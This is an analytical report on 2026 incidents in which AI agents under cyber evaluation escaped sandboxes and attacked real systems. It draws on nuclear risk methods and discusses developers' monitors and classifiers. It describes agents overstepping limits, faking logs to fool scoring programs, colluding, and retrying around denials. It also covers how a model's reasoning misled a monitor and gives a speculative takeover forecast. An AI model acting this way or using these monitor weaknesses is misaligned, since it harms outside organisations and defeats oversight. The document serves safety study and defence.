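The calculation depends on the initiating event being rare and independent of the bypass. For example, servicing the emergency cooling does not make a pipe more likely to burst. Three days without two barriers can therefore be acceptable, because usually nothing goes wrong in that time.

A test of an AI agent's hacking ability supplies its own initiating events. Suppose that testers remove the same two barriers for three days and launch 1,000 runs, and that the agent strays from its task in 1 run in 100. They should expect 10 initiating events, when the plant would expect 0.0008 in the same time. With one barrier left that fails 1 time in 100, the expected number of accidents is

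10 × 0.01 = 0.1

The same bypass is now about 12,000 times as dangerous as it was at the plant. To bring the risk over the three days down to that of a normal year at the plant, the remaining protection would have to fail at most once per million straying agents. The assumed straying rate of 1 in 100 may also be too low, since AISI's agents exceeded their remit in 8% of runs.

A time limit does little to reduce the risk here, because 1,000 runs would still produce about 10 straying agents even if the testers finished them all in one day. The testers could reduce the risk by launching fewer runs, giving agents less cause to stray, or adding barriers that don't interfere with the measurement.

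*Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2000), an NRC guide for inspectors, states that plants should minimise initiating events during maintenance and keep as many safety systems and barriers available as possible. Cyber testers have to do nearly the opposite. Chernobyl's test was closer to a cyber test than to maintenance in this respect, because the operators had to cause the disturbance that the reactor then had to withstand. They cut off the turbine's steam to find out whether it could keep powering the pumps as it slowed.

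The Soviet commission criticised the plant for treating the test as purely electrical. The test affected essential equipment and the protection systems, so the commission thought it should have had approval from the reactor's designers and the regulator, although the rules did not require this. A company would make a similar mistake if it treated a cyber evaluation only as a measurement and left containment to whoever runs the computers.

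### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies began by pausing some work. OpenAI paused all workloads in its research clusters in which its leading models ran code or used tools with internet access, then assessed each one before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones too.

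In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment. It has added a classifier that looks for an agent trying to escape its environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a good compensating measure because it does not interfere with what the test measures. Unlike the usual cyber classifiers, it monitors only the boundary, so an agent can attack its practice target without triggering it.

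OpenAI's equivalent is a set of monitors that read an agent's reasoning and actions during training and evaluations. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. This makes pausing the default for such alerts, whereas on 27 June responders let the run continue despite what they had found. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

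Intervening within an hour would be soon enough to interrupt an attack like the Hugging Face one, which took most of a day to gain its widest access. It would be too slow for the malicious package that Mythos 5 published at Irregular, which was online for only about an hour. Anthropic's classifier suits such cases better because it blocks an action before it happens, if it recognises the threat.

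Neither measure is fully independent of what it guards against. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the monitor and the agent were trained similarly, they may share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

Both companies now restrict internet access during risky tests. OpenAI says that technical controls prevent its high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the environment offline by default. If an outside tester needs a connection, Anthropic and the tester will first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope. Tests like AISI's are still possible, but the decision to open a connection now has to be made together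 with the plan for monitoring it.

Anthropic's other conditions for outside testers address the initiating event as well as the barriers. Testers should confirm that a task can be solved, state the scope in every prompt, and phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network turns out to be open. Irregular's prompts instead stated falsely that there was no access, which may have encouraged the models to believe that the real systems they found were simulated.

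Before each evaluation, testers should verify that the sandbox is sealed. Before a series of runs, they should also have the model look for ways out under close human supervision, offline and ideally inside a second sandbox, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. Testers can then fix any weakness it finds before thousands of unsupervised agents have a chance to use it. A failure to find a way out is less conclusive, because the model may have been unlucky or may not have tried as hard as it would during a long evaluation.

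The conditions do not limit the number of runs, although Anthropic cites the many thousands of runs as one reason why cyber evaluations are so prone to these incidents. OpenAI has focused on stopping runs quickly, with tools that let responders halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. These tools can shorten a bad run, but only after somebody has noticed the problem.

Anthropic is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Like Chernobyl's second key, these would make it harder to start a bypass by accident. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The nuclear rules suggest that one person should consider both requests together, because either may be acceptable alone but not combined with the other.

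### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI went further and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI would apply them earlier, to training, which is sensible because its own agents learned to use the package service during training runs in May.

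Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the document should cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders review the result, and each can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI should also have a plan to pause all affected runs at once if someone discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

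That last provision would have mattered at Chernobyl, because a safety case helps only if new evidence can stop the work. The discovery at Ignalina in 1983 undermined the argument that an RBMK could always shut down safely, but the reactors kept running unchanged. The dissenting report also supplies some of the scrutiny that INSAG found missing from the RBMK's design, though a colleague at the same company is less independent than a regulator.

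OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. A safety case also applies only to a stated context. An argument that relies on production classifiers does not cover a run without them, so a company would need a separate case for its capability evaluations. It has the least evidence for those runs, because it has not yet measured what the model can do.

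### What they have carried out

By the end of August, Anthropic had deployed the new classifier, moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into stronger isolation and restarted both its own evaluations and those of outside testers. It had also resumed most of its reinforcement learning, though some risky environments remained paused for manual review. A search of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling, but it found several misconfigurations that models had exploited without harming outside systems. Anthropic was still fixing these.

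Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work as part of an effort that began in April, and most teams had finished by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the response to those incidents. Anthropic says the earlier work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The effort had therefore concentrated on the company's own systems in the months before an outside tester's open connection caused the incidents.

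OpenAI's changes took longer. In mid-August a significant number of workloads for its Astra models were still waiting for secure environments. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company says it now trains its leading models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines on clusters that are also cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out or contact agents they should not be able to reach. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

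By then OpenAI also said it had introduced safety cases, less than two months after calling them an aspiration. It reports having paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Those pauses are the most convincing evidence that the new rules affect what the company does, because it accepted delays to meet them. The rest of the evidence is OpenAI's description of its own systems. A nuclear plant operator in the United States has to show its risk assessments to an NRC inspector, who checks a sample of them. Neither company has described an equivalent check on each test it runs with safeguards off.

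## What an incident under relaxed conditions can show about a product

The 2026 incidents happened in tests, but most people use these models as products. OpenAI stresses that its agents ran in settings unlike those of its customers. Some outside critics reply that the attack on Hugging Face was a warning regardless of the settings. OpenAI and these critics can agree on the facts and still disagree about the risk, because a test incident provides only part of the information needed to calculate the risk when customers use the product.

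### How common and how dangerous

A *configuration* is one combination of model, safeguards, tools, network access and task. The risk in use is a sum over all configurations:

P(harm) = sum of P(configuration) × P(harm | configuration)

P(configuration) is the share of sessions that run in that configuration, and P(harm | configuration) is the chance of harm in one such session. An incident in testing is evidence about the chance of harm in the configuration where it happened, but only weak evidence about the chance of harm in other configurations. It is also poor evidence of how often customers use the tested configuration, because testers chose it.

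Suppose that customers run 100 million sessions a year, with these invented risks:

| Configuration | Sessions a year | Chance of harm per session | Expected harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | 90 million | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with all production safeguards | 9.99 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| Agent without some of the safeguards | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

Only 1 session in 10,000 lacks safeguards, but those sessions cause about 91% of the harm. Suppose the company had estimated the risk in the last row at 1 in 1,000, then raised it to 1 in 100 after a test incident. Its estimate of the total would rise from 20 harmful sessions a year to 110. If only 10 sessions a year lacked safeguards, the same incident would raise the total from 10.01 to 10.1. To learn which case describes its product, the company has to find out how its customers use the model, because studying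 the incident more closely won't show that.

Some real products fall outside the middle row. OpenAI recommends that customers of Codex, its coding agent, use a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions, so presumably some customers work without it. The similar mode in Claude Code does not check actions that an explicit rule already permits. Customers' agents also often have a command line and an internet connection, because they need both for ordinary work. Two of the three conditions behind the 2026 incidents, powerful tools and a way out to the internet, are therefore normal in use, and the main difference between the incidents and ordinary use is the safeguards.

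An incident can still be informative about other configurations if they use the same model. The chance of harm has two parts:

P(harm | configuration) = P(model strays | configuration) × P(safeguards fail | model strays, configuration)

A test with the classifiers off gives some idea of how readily the model strays, but almost none of how often the classifiers would fail to stop it. The model may also stray less often in the product, since OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that a product's instructions and harness can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

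### Component causes

People who argue about whether the models or the test environments caused the incidents often assume that more blame for one leaves less for the other. Epidemiologists have had the same argument about cancer. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a model of causes that avoids this assumption. A *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces a disease. Each member is a *component cause*, and the set is not sufficient unless all of them are present.

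Rothman draws each sufficient cause as a pie with the components as slices. *The causal pie model*, which applies the idea to biology, repeats his example of the lights in a house. They need a bulb, wiring, a switch in the right position, a power grid and a source of power. If any one is missing, there is no light, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. Rothman and Greenland point out that people nevertheless think of the switch as the cause, because it is usually the last thing to change. At Irregular, everyone knew that the classifiers were off, so the open internet connection, which was a surprise, looked like the cause.

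Rothman and Greenland also give an example with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%.

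The two shares add up to 142% because some cases count towards both. On the simplest reading, 1 of the 12 cases would have happened anyway, 2 needed only alcohol, 3 needed only smoking, and the 6 that needed both are counted twice. Scientists in the 1970s overlooked this when they disputed a claim that work exposures caused up to 40% of cancer. They added up the shares for smoking, diet and alcohol and objected that too little was left. Anyone who calls an AI incident mostly an operational failure, and concludes that misalignment can have played only a small part, makes the same mistake.

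The philosopher J. L. Mackie had earlier analysed causes in general in much the same way, and *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces the pie model back to him. Mackie called a cause an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions. The set is sufficient for the result but unnecessary, because other sets could also produce it. In his best-known example, a short circuit burns down a house, which also requires something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. The missing sprinkler is as much a part of the set as the short circuit, and switched-off classifiers have the same role as the missing sprinkler in the test incidents.

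An incident can result from both missing safeguards and the model's propensity to misbehave. "It would not have happened with the safeguards on" and "the model misbehaved" can therefore both be true, and neither is evidence against the other.

Removing a component prevents only the accidents that depend on it, because other sets of components can produce the same result. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains that a person can develop a disease through any one of several sufficient causes. OpenAI blocked one flaw in its package service in early July, but within about a day of restarting the tests, its agents got online through another. The fix prevented attacks that needed the first flaw, but not attacks by persistent agents that could reach a service with more than one.

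How important one component looks also depends on how common the others are. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that fowl with certain genes develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and calls it genetic. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, attributes the trait to diet.

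This is a good reason to be careful when applying test findings to products. An open internet connection stands out as the cause of an incident when most test environments are sealed. Nearly all products are online, so the connection would explain very little of the difference between harmful and harmless sessions. Most of that difference would have to come from the model, the task, the safeguards and the users. The model's propensity would still be present in products that don't use Irregular's faulty network.

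### Anthropic's revised explanation

In July, Anthropic explained its incidents mainly as operational failures. By September it had added misalignment to the explanation and conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude had said. INSAG's explanation of Chernobyl also changed, shifting from the operators towards the design of the reactor.

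The evidence against Mythos 5 was the most serious. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool results it had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it seldom did so while pursuing its task.

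The comparison is not quite fair to the model, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while the model in the incident was working on something else. It did not address the question in 27% of its reasoning. But in another 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, so inattention does not explain most of the gap.

Anthropic also paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although it had seen more signs that it was on the real internet. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with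 13% otherwise. These answers are weak evidence because they changed with the wording of the question, but they suggest that the model's stated belief depended on more than the evidence it had seen.

When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model's statements changed more than its actions. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also gave hints that it was less certain than its statements suggested, though Anthropic considers those results inconclusive on their own.

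Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes in 89% of its answers. It also said in 75% that it was authorised to access the system, apparently because the site was reachable from the exercise and shared the fictional company's name. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not cover them. So the model's behaviour cannot be excused by a false belief that everything was simulated.

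Anthropic was optimistic in July partly because the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. The model had tested at length whether the internet was real, but it described only 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy put the figure at 66%. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped largely by luck.

Anthropic found no single root cause for these problems, but it regrets one training decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the version trained without these tasks much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now believes that leaving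 out the tasks probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. This is important for products because customers received a model with the same training.

The revised account still calls the configuration error, which exposed a second failure in the model, the "proximate cause". Rothman and Greenland note that lawyers use this term for a component more directly connected to the outcome, or more responsible for it. Anthropic may reasonably rank the components this way when deciding what a tester should fix first, but the ranking does not make the model's behaviour a smaller part of the cause. A customer who already has an internet connection would want a different ranking.

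### The hole at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission systematically analyzes near misses by taking the failures that occurred as given and calculating the chance that the remaining barriers would also have failed. In the plant's event trees, analysts assign a failure probability of 1 to a component that failed, but keep the ordinary failure probability for a component that worked, since it may have worked by luck. If the problem lasted for some time, they calculate how much it increased the probability of damage to the reactor core over that period.

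In February 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio examined the nozzles where the control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), three nozzles had cracked and were leaking, and one of them came loose during repair. Corrosion had made a deep cavity in the vessel head, where the carbon steel is normally 165 millimetres thick. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only a thin layer of stainless steel had kept the hole from going all the way through.

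Some of the plant's high-pressure pumps also had design faults, and debris might have clogged the sump that collects water for reuse. If the steel layer had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor, and the plant would have needed the pumps to replace it and later to recirculate water from the sump. The corrosion made such a leak more likely, and the pump and sump problems made the plant less able to cope with one. An analyst who considered each problem alone would have underestimated the combined risk.

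The NRC (2004) therefore assessed them together over the year before the discovery. Its final estimate was that they increased the probability of core damage by 0.006, or about 1 in 167. If 167 plants had each spent a year in the same condition, one would expect about one additional accident with core damage. The NRC calls a precursor "significant" if the increase is more than 1 in 1,000, and this increase was six times that threshold.

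The figure of 1 in 167 applies to a plant already in this condition and does not include the chance of getting into it. If one plant in 100 spent a year in this condition, this would add 0.01 × 0.006, or 6 in 100,000, to the average plant's yearly risk. This is the configuration formula again. Precursor analysis estimates how dangerous a configuration is, but how often it occurs has to be counted separately.

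### Applying the method to an AI test

An analyst can treat an AI incident as a precursor to something worse, such as an agent doing lasting damage to an outside organisation. Suppose that the agent has strayed and found a way online, and take both as given. Suppose also that monitoring misses such an agent 1 time in 10 and that the target's own defences fail 1 time in 10. In a test with the classifier off, the chance of serious damage is

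1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

In a product whose classifier misses the attack 1 time in 100, it is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Because the testers removed the classifier on purpose, counting it as failed would be right for the test but wrong for the product. But a company that says its production safeguards "would have blocked" an incident is in effect assigning them a failure probability of zero. An NRC analyst would not assign zero to a pump, even one that had worked every time.

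AISI's incident illustrates why a lucky outcome should not count in a product's favor. An agent's attempt failed because a human maintainer refused its malicious code. A precursor analysis would replace that refusal with the probability that a maintainer accepts such code when several invented people press for it. That probability is unknown but surely not zero.

The remaining safeguards may also be weaker than usual after an agent has misbehaved. METR found that OpenAI's agents extensively researched how to fake their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had at least once disguised one command as another, though always on a small scale. The disguises were meant to fool the automated scoring program, but they could also mislead a person reading the transcripts.

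OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means that the agents never altered a stored log and METR means that the log accurately recorded a disguised command. Either way, a monitor's miss rate on ordinary agents understates its miss rate on an agent that is hiding what it does.

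### Errors in both directions

Tests often exaggerate the risk because testers relax the safeguards to see the most that a model can do. But several features of ordinary use can make the risk higher than the tests indicate.

| Feature | In the 2026 tests | In use | Estimate based on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and review of actions | Off | Usually on | Too high |
| Task | Hacking, sometimes with no legitimate solution | Mostly ordinary work | Too high |
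| Working time | Many hours, sometimes days | Usually shorter | Too high |
| Aims of the user | To measure the model | Sometimes to cause harm | Too low |
| Number of runs | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Far more | Too low for total harm |
| Access to real systems | Through an error or a break-in, or only to the open internet | Customers may hand over credentials and permissions | Too low |

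More runs can cancel out a large improvement in safety. Suppose a testing programme has 100,000 runs and an incident rate of 1 in 50,000, so two incidents are expected. If customers run a billion sessions a year, the product has to be 10,000 times safer per session to keep the expected number at two. It would be that much safer if instructions made straying 100 times rarer and a reviewer caught 99% of the remaining cases.

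That calculation assumes that the reviewer catches cases that get past the instructions as reliably as any others. If it catches only 90% of them, the expected number rises to 20. Anthropic found that the written reasoning of Mythos 5 could lead both the model and a monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The sessions in which a model's reasoning leads it to disregard its instructions may therefore be the hardest for a reviewer to judge.

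Malicious users change the task as well as the number of runs. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score, and much of what they gained was useless to them. A criminal would choose a target worth attacking and keep directing the agents towards it. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, but in the same report it says it expects attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents. It thinks companies should treat attacks by such groups, more sophisticated than the one by its own agents, as a credible near-term threat.

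Classifiers are the main defence against such users. Anthropic believes it would be very difficult to get an attack of this kind past the classifiers on its recent models. But a determined user searches for requests that a classifier misses, much as an agent searches a sandbox for weak points. The miss rate for the most persistent attackers is therefore at least as high as the rate for typical misuse.

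The access an agent is given may matter even when nobody intends harm. Opus 4.7 treated being able to reach a system as permission to use it. That mistake is harmless in a sealed test, but a company's agent may be able to reach the customer database, the payment system and the backups because an administrator gave it broad access to save time. The agent could do serious damage there without breaking into anything, and a classifier designed to detect hacking might detect only ordinary commands.

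### Ordinary use or a warning

OpenAI and Anthropic have a good case that the tests do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI's classifiers are designed to block dangerous hacking tasks before they reach the model, which makes the most worrying configuration rare. Its product instructions and review of risky actions add protection, and the research model behind most of the attack was never intended for customers. Anthropic adds that ordinary users do not tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's models kept to their assigned exercise, did not try to hide what they were doing and in some cases tried to stop.

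The weakest part of this case is its assumption that the dangerous conditions are rare. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but says it does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear authorisation arise there. Both sound common in office work, where files go missing and people forget to say what an assistant is allowed to do. At OpenAI, an agent first attacked the package service because it could not open some links in a spreadsheet task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, was already a public product. Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that its models were capable of misalignment this severe.

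Critics of OpenAI's report argue that developers will always set some impossible tasks and misconfigure some networks, so a model that behaves well only when nobody makes such mistakes is not safe. They accept that OpenAI's production safeguards would probably have caught the attack, but they regard this as a minimum test of the company's security and say the safeguards don't change the model's propensity to misbehave. They think OpenAI too readily counts containing misbehaviour as progress in reducing that propensity.

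One of the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, speaking only for herself, is more alarmed. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated on long projects to deceive a scoring program, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Six months earlier, the best-known cheating by AI agents involved single agents that edited a test or read an answer file. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within another six months or so. More capable models could then join them, until the company no longer controlled the systems it was developing. Such agents would have reason to hide from people as well as from a scoring program, so there might not be another warning this clear.

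This forecast goes well beyond what the incident shows, and it relies too heavily on one change over the previous six months to predict the next six. The agents were not trying to take over OpenAI, and most of them ran on one model with unusual training. Anthropic's newer models also behaved less recklessly than Mythos 5 in simulations of the incidents, which is some evidence that recklessness does not simply rise with capability.

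But OpenAI's argument about product settings does not address her concern about what happens inside the companies. OpenAI itself says that internal research often runs without the safeguards that protect customers. The configuration was rare among products but ordinary in the laboratory, where the most capable models arrive first. The production safeguards therefore deserve considerable weight when a company is deciding whether to let Codex work on its code, but they are very weak evidence that OpenAI can control its next research model unless OpenAI uses them on that model too.

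## Re-running the incidents with one condition changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their production safeguards would have stopped the 2026 incidents, and both have run experiments to check. The usual method is *replay*, in which researchers take the record of an incident, change one condition and measure how the outcome differs. They may restore a safeguard that was off, or edit the evidence the model saw, for instance by adding a sign that its target was a real company. If the harmful behaviour then stops, the original condition was probably one of the component causes of the incident.

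### How a replay works

The record of an agent's run is a text containing its instructions, its reasoning, its commands and their results. A language model has no other memory of the run, so researchers can return it to an earlier moment by giving it the text up to that point. Its next step is partly random, so they can sample that step many times to estimate how often the model would act the same way. When Anthropic returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it committed to publishing its malicious package, the model held back in about 23% of samples.

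A safeguard is easier to test, because researchers only have to run it over the recorded actions and count how many it flags. But the agent took those actions when nothing stopped it. If a classifier had blocked action 100, the agent would have tried something else at action 101, and the rest of the record would no longer apply. To see what it would have tried, researchers have to keep sampling the agent's actions while a second model simulates the result of each command. The longer they continue, the more the outcome depends on the simulated results.

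A replay also includes everything that came before the edit. An agent that has already spent hours attacking strangers may continue mainly because it has been doing so, and Anthropic warns that this could explain some of the misbehaviour in its replays.

### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

In its main experiment, OpenAI ran ExploitGym tasks with a changed set-up and measured how often the models compromised systems outside their task. The rate with a product's harness and system prompt could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses for research models.

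OpenAI's report gives this result in two passages but calls it preliminary in only one. The passages also name different harnesses, ChatGPT and Codex, so either two products gave similar results or one of the names is a mistake. The report gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs, and its phrase "can drop" suggests a best case more than an average.

The missing numbers matter because they determine how large a reduction OpenAI could claim. If the original rate was 10%, a hundredfold reduction would bring it to 0.1%, and OpenAI would need about 3,000 runs without a case to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low. With 300 clean runs, it could claim only a tenfold reduction.

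OpenAI also changed the system prompt and the harness at the same time. The Codex system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, while the harness determines which tools it has and how it uses them. If the prompt produced most of the reduction, the models were less inclined to stray, but if the harness did, they may just have had fewer ways to stray. Testing each prompt in each harness, which would take four sets of runs, would separate the two explanations.

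It would also help to know whether the product's prompt lowers the models' scores on the tasks. Unlike a classifier, an instruction to leave other people's systems alone doesn't necessarily hide what the model can do. If the scores don't drop, testers could keep that safeguard in place during capability evaluations with almost no downside.

OpenAI also ran its action-review model on records from the attack on Hugging Face and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many records it tested or what the agents would have done after a refusal. In addition, 1,200 agents sharing their discoveries could have used the dangerous actions the model missed.

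The company also says that its current monitor of the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is long enough to stop an attack if somebody acts on the alert, but replaying the monitor cannot test whether anyone would, and in June responders let the run continue.

### Anthropic's safeguards on its own incidents

Anthropic published more detailed results, covering several safeguards and three of its four incidents. It left out the early Opus 4.6 case, which it had found only recently.

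| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, reading the whole record | Blocked near the start | Blocked near the start | Blocked near the start |
| Cyber classifiers, reading only the actions | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
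| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | No figure given | Flagged nothing |

The cyber classifiers look strongest. Anthropic tested three versions, and each would have blocked all three incidents. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session.

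Auto mode is a Claude Code feature that checks each proposed action before it runs. If it denies an action, the agent learns the reason and can try something else, so the share of actions denied is not the same as the chance of stopping an attack. After a denial, Opus 4.7 usually stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the denial with a slightly different action, and auto mode often blocked that too.

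After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to approve the action. If each of Mythos 5's attempts had an independent 34% chance of getting through, at least one of the first three would succeed about 71% of the time (1 − 0.66³). The real figure is probably much lower, because a classifier that has blocked one version of an action is likely to block a similar one. Anthropic believes auto mode would have broadly stopped the model but concedes it did not test this enough to know how often Mythos 5 would get past a block.

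Auto mode's instructions tell it not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects that it failed on the internal research model because the run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. The model was breaking into strangers' computers with the same commands it would have used on practice targets. A safeguard that makes an exception for legitimate hacking has to identify whose computer the model is attacking, and that identification had gone wrong at Irregular.

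After the incidents, Anthropic built monitors to detect sandbox escapes. It has since replayed the incidents with these monitors and reports that they catch this behaviour reliably. This is weaker evidence than the other results because Anthropic built the monitors knowing what had happened, and a new monitor should at least catch the cases that prompted it. An incident that its designers have never seen would be a harder test.

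### Blocked at the first lines

Anthropic's classifiers blocked each exercise within its first 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), which contained little more than the instructions. Anthropic explains that the instructions describe an offensive hacking exercise, which the classifiers routinely block. They would have blocked each exercise just as quickly if the model had gone on to behave perfectly.

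The result therefore shows that a customer could not have run this exercise in a product with those classifiers. That protection keeps a dangerous configuration out of ordinary use. But the result doesn't show what the model would do, or what the classifiers would catch, in the tasks that customers are allowed to run. The OpenAI agent that first attacked the package service was filling in a spreadsheet, and instructions for a spreadsheet contain nothing for a cyber classifier to flag.

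Anthropic partly addressed this by giving the classifiers only the models' actions, without the instructions. The classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each record, so they would plausibly catch an agent that started hacking in the middle of an innocent task. However, many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the public internet, when it was attacking its practice target as instructed. Anthropic does not separate these authorised attacks from the unauthorised ones in its figure.

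Some of the worst conduct also did not look like hacking. Mythos 5 took hundreds of actions trying email providers and looking for a phone number so it could open an account. At AISI, one agent invented people to pressure a maintainer. Researchers could test whether a product would stop an agent that strays from permitted work by taking only the turns after the model left its exercise, pairing them with the instructions for an ordinary programming job, and running the classifiers on the result.

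The results also depend on which product the customer has. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable, the widely available version, has stricter cyber safeguards. Organisations that pass a verification process can use Mythos. A replay with Fable's classifiers is of little use to these organisations, which are the customers most likely to give the model hacking tasks.

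Classifiers also change. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 did in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are equally robust, but its published replay used older classifiers. The replay should be easy to repeat whenever a classifier changes, since the records already exist.

### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

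The most worrying result came from the offline monitor, which reviews records after the fact. It consists of a version of Opus 4.8 instructed to look for dangerous behaviour, followed by a second filter. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, though it is also supposed to catch unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the records and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

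The reasoning misled the monitor because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Publishing a malicious package to a simulated registry harms nobody, so the monitor concluded that the exercise permitted it. Without the reasoning, the monitor judged the actions themselves and reached a different conclusion about many of them.

Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, so if Anthropic tested all of them, flagging 1% would produce about 19 flags. But Anthropic judges that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. A few scattered flags would be hard to tell from false alarms, especially in the record of a hacking exercise.

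The model's mistaken conclusion removed its own reason to stop and also led the monitor to find nothing to report, so one error disabled two barriers. A model can mislead a monitor through an honest mistake as easily as through deception.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem, even though reading it led a monitor to miss one incident. The monitor flagged the research model's incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. When the monitor saw only the commands and results, it flagged nothing, perhaps because they did not make clear that anyone had been harmed.

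One remedy is to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate whenever either run raises an alarm. These results suggest this would have caught all three incidents, but with more false alarms. Anthropic says it will soon make its offline monitoring more robust to biased reasoning, and it has added a separate classifier for this kind of incident in the meantime.

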